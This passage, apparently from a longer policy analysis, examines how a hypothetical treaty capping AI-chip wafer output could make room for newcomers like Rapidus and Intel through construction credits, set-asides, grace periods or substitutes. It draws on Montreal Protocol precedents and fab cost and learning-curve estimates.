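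The construction credits raise the total by 10 per cent. To get back to the cap, officials divide every limit by 1.1, which lowers the other producers' combined limits by 108,000 wafers a year. The set-aside cuts every producer's limit by 3 per cent, including Intel's, and lowers the others' combined limits by 35,640 wafers. Rapidus plans to charge about $20,000 a wafer, less than TSMC charges, according to *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC* (Shilov, 2026). At that price, the others would lose sales of about $2.2 billion a year under the scaled-back credits and $710 million under the set-aside. Scarcity would push prices up, which might make up much of that loss.

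The credits look generous to newcomers only because the example gives them to nobody else. A construction credit open to all producers would mainly reward those building the most, and the incumbents are building too. The OECD finds that most investment in new capacity is in the largest chipmaking economies and comes mostly from the largest firms already operating there. If the other producers could claim credit for another 600,000 wafers, scaling back would leave Rapidus with 37,500 and Intel with 45,000.

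A set-aside has its own weakness, because more firms may apply for a share. Elon Musk's planned Terafab, whose cost LaPedus discusses in *Foundryecosystem Report*, would be an obvious applicant. Split three ways, the 36,000 wafers a year come to 12,000 each. Ten applicants would get 3,600 each, or 300 a month, which is too few to be useful. The European refrigerant reserve failed its serious newcomers in this way, so a reserve for chips would need a minimum award and a rule for who gets it when there isn't enough for every applicant.

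### Why rich countries might still get an allowance

The fairness argument for the Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay does not apply to Japan or the United States. India, which is also trying to enter the industry, would have a better claim based on poverty.

Rich countries can also get allowances because a treaty needs their consent. Norway, Iceland and Australia got higher emissions limits at Kyoto because other countries wanted them to join. The United States could block a chip cap outright. Japan's leverage comes more from its chipmaking suppliers than from Rapidus, which depends on foreign machines and a foreign process. *Pax Silica*, an analysis from Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, describes Japan as the leader in ultra-pure materials and critical machinery for chipmaking. Without Japanese cooperation, the incumbents would find it hard to enforce a cap or run their own plants.

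However, nobody knows what it would take for Japan to consent. It might join in exchange for a guaranteed supply of chips and the right to keep Rapidus as a maker of chips for cars and robots. Its public statements about Rapidus suggest it would ask for more, but governments usually start a negotiation by asking for more than they would accept.

### A delay with nothing after it

Rapidus would prefer a grace period. Ten years without a limit would let it finish developing its process, fill its plant and build a record. At the planned 25,000 wafers a month, it could make 300,000 a year, a quarter of the hypothetical cap. If the plant made only AI chips, all of that output would come on top of the cap.

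Unlike the Montreal delay, this one would have no phase-out or substitute to follow it. It would expire when the plant was at its most productive, while customers still wanted its chips and the government still wanted the jobs. Everyone involved would have reason to ask for an extension, and judging by the history of TRIPS, the intellectual property agreement, they might get several.

Governments could limit the damage by capping latecomers' output during the grace period and deducting the same total from everyone else's allowances. But that would amount to a set-aside, which would be simpler to write into the treaty directly.

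### Construction credit for a late plant

The Montreal construction credit required builders to finish within about three years and three months of the treaty's adoption. The same interval in a chip treaty adopted at the end of 2026 would set a deadline around April 2030. Rapidus now expects full-scale production of AI chips in fiscal 2028 or later. If it reaches full-scale production by the end of that fiscal year, in March 2029, it would have at least a year to spare.

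A treaty adopted at the end of 2024 would have set the deadline around April 2028. Until this month, Rapidus planned to have its AI chips in production just before then. With the delay it announced on 3 December, it would have lost the whole credit, after Japan had spent about 2.6 trillion yen.

Drafters would also have to define "finished". Rapidus already has its building and pilot line, so it would pass a test based on construction. It might later pass one based on capacity while still unable to make a working AI chip, because the OECD and the industry measure capacity as the largest number of wafers a plant can process in a month, whether or not the chips work. A test based on sales of AI chips would be much stricter, but it would penalise the sensible practice of starting mass production with technically easier products. 环球网 notes that TSMC too starts this way and issues separate design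 kits for different uses.

A credit granted in stages would be fairer. Rapidus might get a third of it when the machines are in place and the rest when it sells AI chips. Any part unclaimed by a final date would return to the other producers. This reduces the risk of losing the whole credit over a delay of a few months, though it also gives a government a reason to buy machines early to secure the first third.

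Intel would pass almost any test of whether it is building fabs, which might be a problem for everyone else. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that Intel cancelled plants in three countries and then ran out of capacity. If those projects had carried a valuable quota, Intel might have kept them going on paper. *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Intel's next process, 14A, is due to begin high-volume production that year, so a 2030 deadline would also leave Intel enough time.

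Intel doesn't need credit for unfinished buildings, though. Output of 18A, its newest process in production, reportedly reached up to 15,000 wafers a month at both sites (Shilov, 2026, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims*). At that rate, Intel could make the 12,000 AI wafers a year that the example allows it in less than a month. It lacks permission to put more AI chips on those wafers, and customers who want them. In November, its chief executive said Intel had signed its first outside customer for 18A (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*), although it had announced Microsoft as one in 2024.

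### Could a small quota keep a plant open?

A plant's minimum efficient scale is the smallest output at which cost per unit is close to its lowest. In chipmaking this scale is large, mainly because the machines are expensive and work at different speeds.

The Memory Guy's *Why are NAND Flash Fabs so Huge?* uses an imaginary plant that sands, paints and dries wafers to explain the problem. A sander handles three wafers an hour, a painter two and a dryer seven. The smallest line that keeps every machine busy has 14 sanders, 21 painters and 6 dryers, and produces 42 wafers an hour. Producing fewer means paying for idle machines. A real plant has hundreds of steps, and some of its tools cost tens of millions of dollars.

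The same article reports a model by the consultant Scotten Jones of wafer costs at different plant sizes. In a plant making 8,000 wafers a month, each wafer costs 50 per cent more than in one making a million, while at 70,000 a month it costs only 5 per cent more. The model covers flash memory, which uses different equipment from AI chips, so the exact figures do not carry over. But they suggest that a smallish plant is possible, though expensive.

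For processors and other logic chips, the best published figures are older. SemiWiki, an industry site, put the average capacity of a foundry plant using full-size wafers at about 34,000 wafers a month at the end of 2017 and expected it to reach nearly 44,000 by the end of 2025. The site doubted that the American foundry GlobalFoundries could compete at 7 nanometres, then the newest generation, with a planned capacity of 15,000 wafers a month. Rapidus's target of 25,000 falls between that plan and the average.

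The quotas in the invented example are far smaller. Rapidus would get 1,500 wafers a month from the set-aside and about 4,500 from the scaled-back credit. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month costs $28 billion to $30 billion at 2 nanometres, up from about $16 billion at 5 nanometres. An earlier consultancy estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab* was also $28 billion. Half of that, $14 billion, is a rough and probably low figure for a plant the size of Rapidus's. The table spreads this cost over five years of production.

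| Wafers sold a year | Share of planned capacity | Plant cost per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 100% | $9,300 |
| 140,000 | 47% | $20,000 |
| 54,545 | 18% | $51,300 |
| 18,000 | 6% | $155,600 |

At $20,000 a wafer, Rapidus would have to sell 140,000 wafers a year to recover the cost of the plant, before paying for staff, materials or research. Depending on the quota, at least 85,000 to 122,000 of those wafers would have to be for chips that the cap did not cover.

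A small AI quota could sustain Rapidus only if the treaty counted AI chips alone. If the cap covered every advanced wafer, a quota that size would force its plant to close. Even under a cap on AI chips alone, Rapidus would struggle, because it had expected AI chips to bring in its large orders. Intel is in a much better position, since its own processors already fill its plants.

Japan could also write off its investment in the plant. SemiWiki put depreciation, the yearly charge for buildings and machines, at roughly 60 per cent of the cost of a leading-edge wafer, so sales would need to cover only the other 40 per cent or so. That would keep the plant running, but as a permanent public service that hardly resembled a business, and Japan would still have to pay for each new generation of technology.

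GlobalFoundries left the leading edge because of the cost of new generations. In August 2018 it stopped developing its 7-nanometre process, although it was already installing its first extreme ultraviolet scanner. AnandTech's *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development* explains that each new process costs billions to develop, which a foundry has to spread over a great many chips. GlobalFoundries had a single leading-edge plant, with a total capacity of 60,000 wafers a month. IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries CTO on Why the Company Abandoned the “Bleeding Edge”* reports that it moved money and attention to more specialised chips. Rapidus plans a smaller plant and a newer process, so it looks commercially weaker than GlobalFoundries did. The cap might help Rapidus if the treaty also slowed the race to the next generation.

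### Learning on a small quota

Small plants also learn more slowly. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) estimated that a foundry's cost falls by about 22 per cent each time its experience doubles. They used 17,089 survey responses from chip designers about the wafers they bought from foundries between 2004 and 2019. A foundry learns about seven times as much from a wafer it makes itself as from one made abroad, but so many more are made abroad that a newcomer may get most of its knowledge from them. This knowledge probably spreads through equipment makers such as ASML, customers who use several foundries, and engineers who change jobs.

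A rough calculation based on those estimates, using the invented quotas, treats the other producers as one large producer, assumes nobody has prior experience and counts only AI wafers. Under the set-aside, Rapidus's experience after a year is its own 18,000 wafers plus about a seventh of the large producer's, or roughly 183,000. The large producer's experience is 1,159,000 wafers, more than six times as much. The table gives Rapidus's cost per wafer as a multiple of the large producer's.

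| Rapidus's yearly quota | If knowledge crosses borders | If each firm learns only from its own wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | 1.9 times | 4.5 times |
| 54,545 | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |

In this calculation, tripling the quota hardly helps Rapidus if firms can share knowledge, and Rapidus would do better with the smaller quota and open exchange than with the larger quota and no exchange. A treaty's rules on research and technical help could therefore matter more to Rapidus than the size of its allowance. The gap also never closes, because with fixed quotas every firm's experience grows in the same proportion.

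The calculation depends on uncertain estimates. Goldberg and colleagues inferred costs from prices because they had no direct cost data. They take newcomers' lower prices at entry, compared with the leaders', as a sign that newcomers had learned from other firms, but they cannot rule out that governments subsidised the newcomers' first years. Their data also end well before 2-nanometre chips. Rapidus would use the same process for its standard chips and its AI chips, so it would also learn from making the standard chips.

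Deliberate engineering effort can partly make up for low production volume. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that yields improve because engineers work to improve them, not through production alone. That is encouraging for Rapidus, which has many engineers and few wafers, but The Chip Insider's *Megafabs* (2008) argues that big plants solve yield problems sooner because they can assign more engineers to them.

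None of this would help much without foreign partners. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Taiwan's began with a public pilot plant working with the American company RCA. TSMC, the company with most to lose if Rapidus succeeds, came out of that programme and so started in much the same way as Rapidus.

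### Substitutes for a production quota

Each government could accept something other than wafers from its own factory. Whether it should depends on why it wanted the factory.

#### Payment

The Multilateral Fund paid CFC makers for the profits they would lose. Rapidus has no profits to measure, so negotiators would probably start from what Japan has spent. A levy of $1,000 on each of the other producers' 1,188,000 wafers would raise about $1.2 billion a year. At that rate, covering a $14 billion plant would take nearly 12 years, but Rapidus would need most of the money at the start.

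Money would not directly buy Japan secure supplies or its own industry, and Intel has even less use for it. Intel's finance chief said in December that the company did not need to raise money (Shilov, 2026, *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals*).

#### Guaranteed supply

If Japan mainly fears a shortage, the incumbents could promise it chips. A loose version of that promise already exists. In December 2025 the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and several others signed Pax Silica, a declaration on the chip supply chain. The Elcano Royal Institute reads it as meaning that members would have priority over other customers in a disruption, and that the group might set up shared reserves and supply insurance. But the declaration is not binding, and Taiwan attended only as a guest.

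Taiwan's absence matters because a promise to supply chips could not be kept if the plants there stopped. More than 90 per cent of TSMC's capacity is on the island, according to SemiAnalysis. A reserve of finished chips stored in Japan would be more useful than a promise, at least for the few years before the chips became obsolete. But it would also be a large stock of the chips the treaty was meant to limit, so inspectors would have to keep it under seal.

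#### A share in another firm's output

Japan could instead own a claim on part of another company's production. Rapidus might hold a quota of 18,000 wafers and have TSMC make them at Kumamoto. Rapidus would gain income and customers, and the chips would be made in Japan. Something similar may happen without a treaty. Shilov also reported in December that some of Intel's customers were considering buying shares or paying in advance to secure future capacity.

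A claim on TSMC's output would replace Rapidus's chips, but its holder would not learn to make them. The study of process innovation found that some of what engineers discover is specific to the plant where they discover it, and that part of this knowledge is lost even when a firm moves its own process to another site.

Rapidus might still find it useful to lend its quota to an incumbent each year until its own AI chips worked, then take it back. The Montreal rules on transferred production offer a model, since a country that lent its rights kept the credit for them. Without a final date, though, Rapidus could live on the income from lending and never finish developing its manufacturing process. If it were still lending after, say, five years, the quota should go to another newcomer.

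### More suppliers, more risk

A set-aside would add little to the world's security of supply in normal years. If an earthquake or a blockade stopped production in Taiwan, 18,000 wafers from Hokkaido would replace only a small fraction of the loss. Having the plant already built would matter because it could make many more wafers if the treaty allowed it. Drafters could let newcomers use the quota of any plant that a disaster had shut, which would keep the total within the cap.

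The OECD warns that two foundries' processes may not be interchangeable even when both are labelled with the same number of nanometres. A company that had designed its chip only for TSMC could not simply send the design to Rapidus or Intel in an emergency. Some customers would need to be using the newcomers already, which is a reason to give Rapidus and Intel a working quota rather than keep a plant empty as a reserve.

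But the standard chips that would pay for Rapidus's plant use the same 2-nanometre process as its AI chips, which makes the plant risky. If Japan left the treaty, Rapidus could in principle raise its AI output more than sixteenfold, from its quota of 18,000 wafers to its capacity of 300,000. Intel could do something similar. Even while the treaty held, inspectors would have to check which designs each plant was printing, because counting wafers would not distinguish AI chips from standard ones, and the OECD notes that the two main industry databases do not divide a plant's capacity by process.

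Refusing Intel an allowance would do almost nothing about this risk, because its plants already exist. Rapidus is harder to decide, because it would add a country that can't make such chips today, although Japan would still depend on foreign suppliers. If Japan would consent only with an allowance for Rapidus, 18,000 wafers within a fixed total would be a small concession. If a reliable supply would be enough for Japan to join, the incumbents would gain nothing by accepting a new producer.

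China would complicate any such deal. A 3 per cent cut would also fall on Chinese producers, and the wafers they gave up would go to an American company and a Japanese one. Letting Chinese firms apply to the reserve would hardly satisfy China if they got only a third of 36,000 wafers. A set-aside could probably accommodate Rapidus and Intel, but it is much too small to resolve what China's share should be, and the parties would have to agree on that before there could be a cap.
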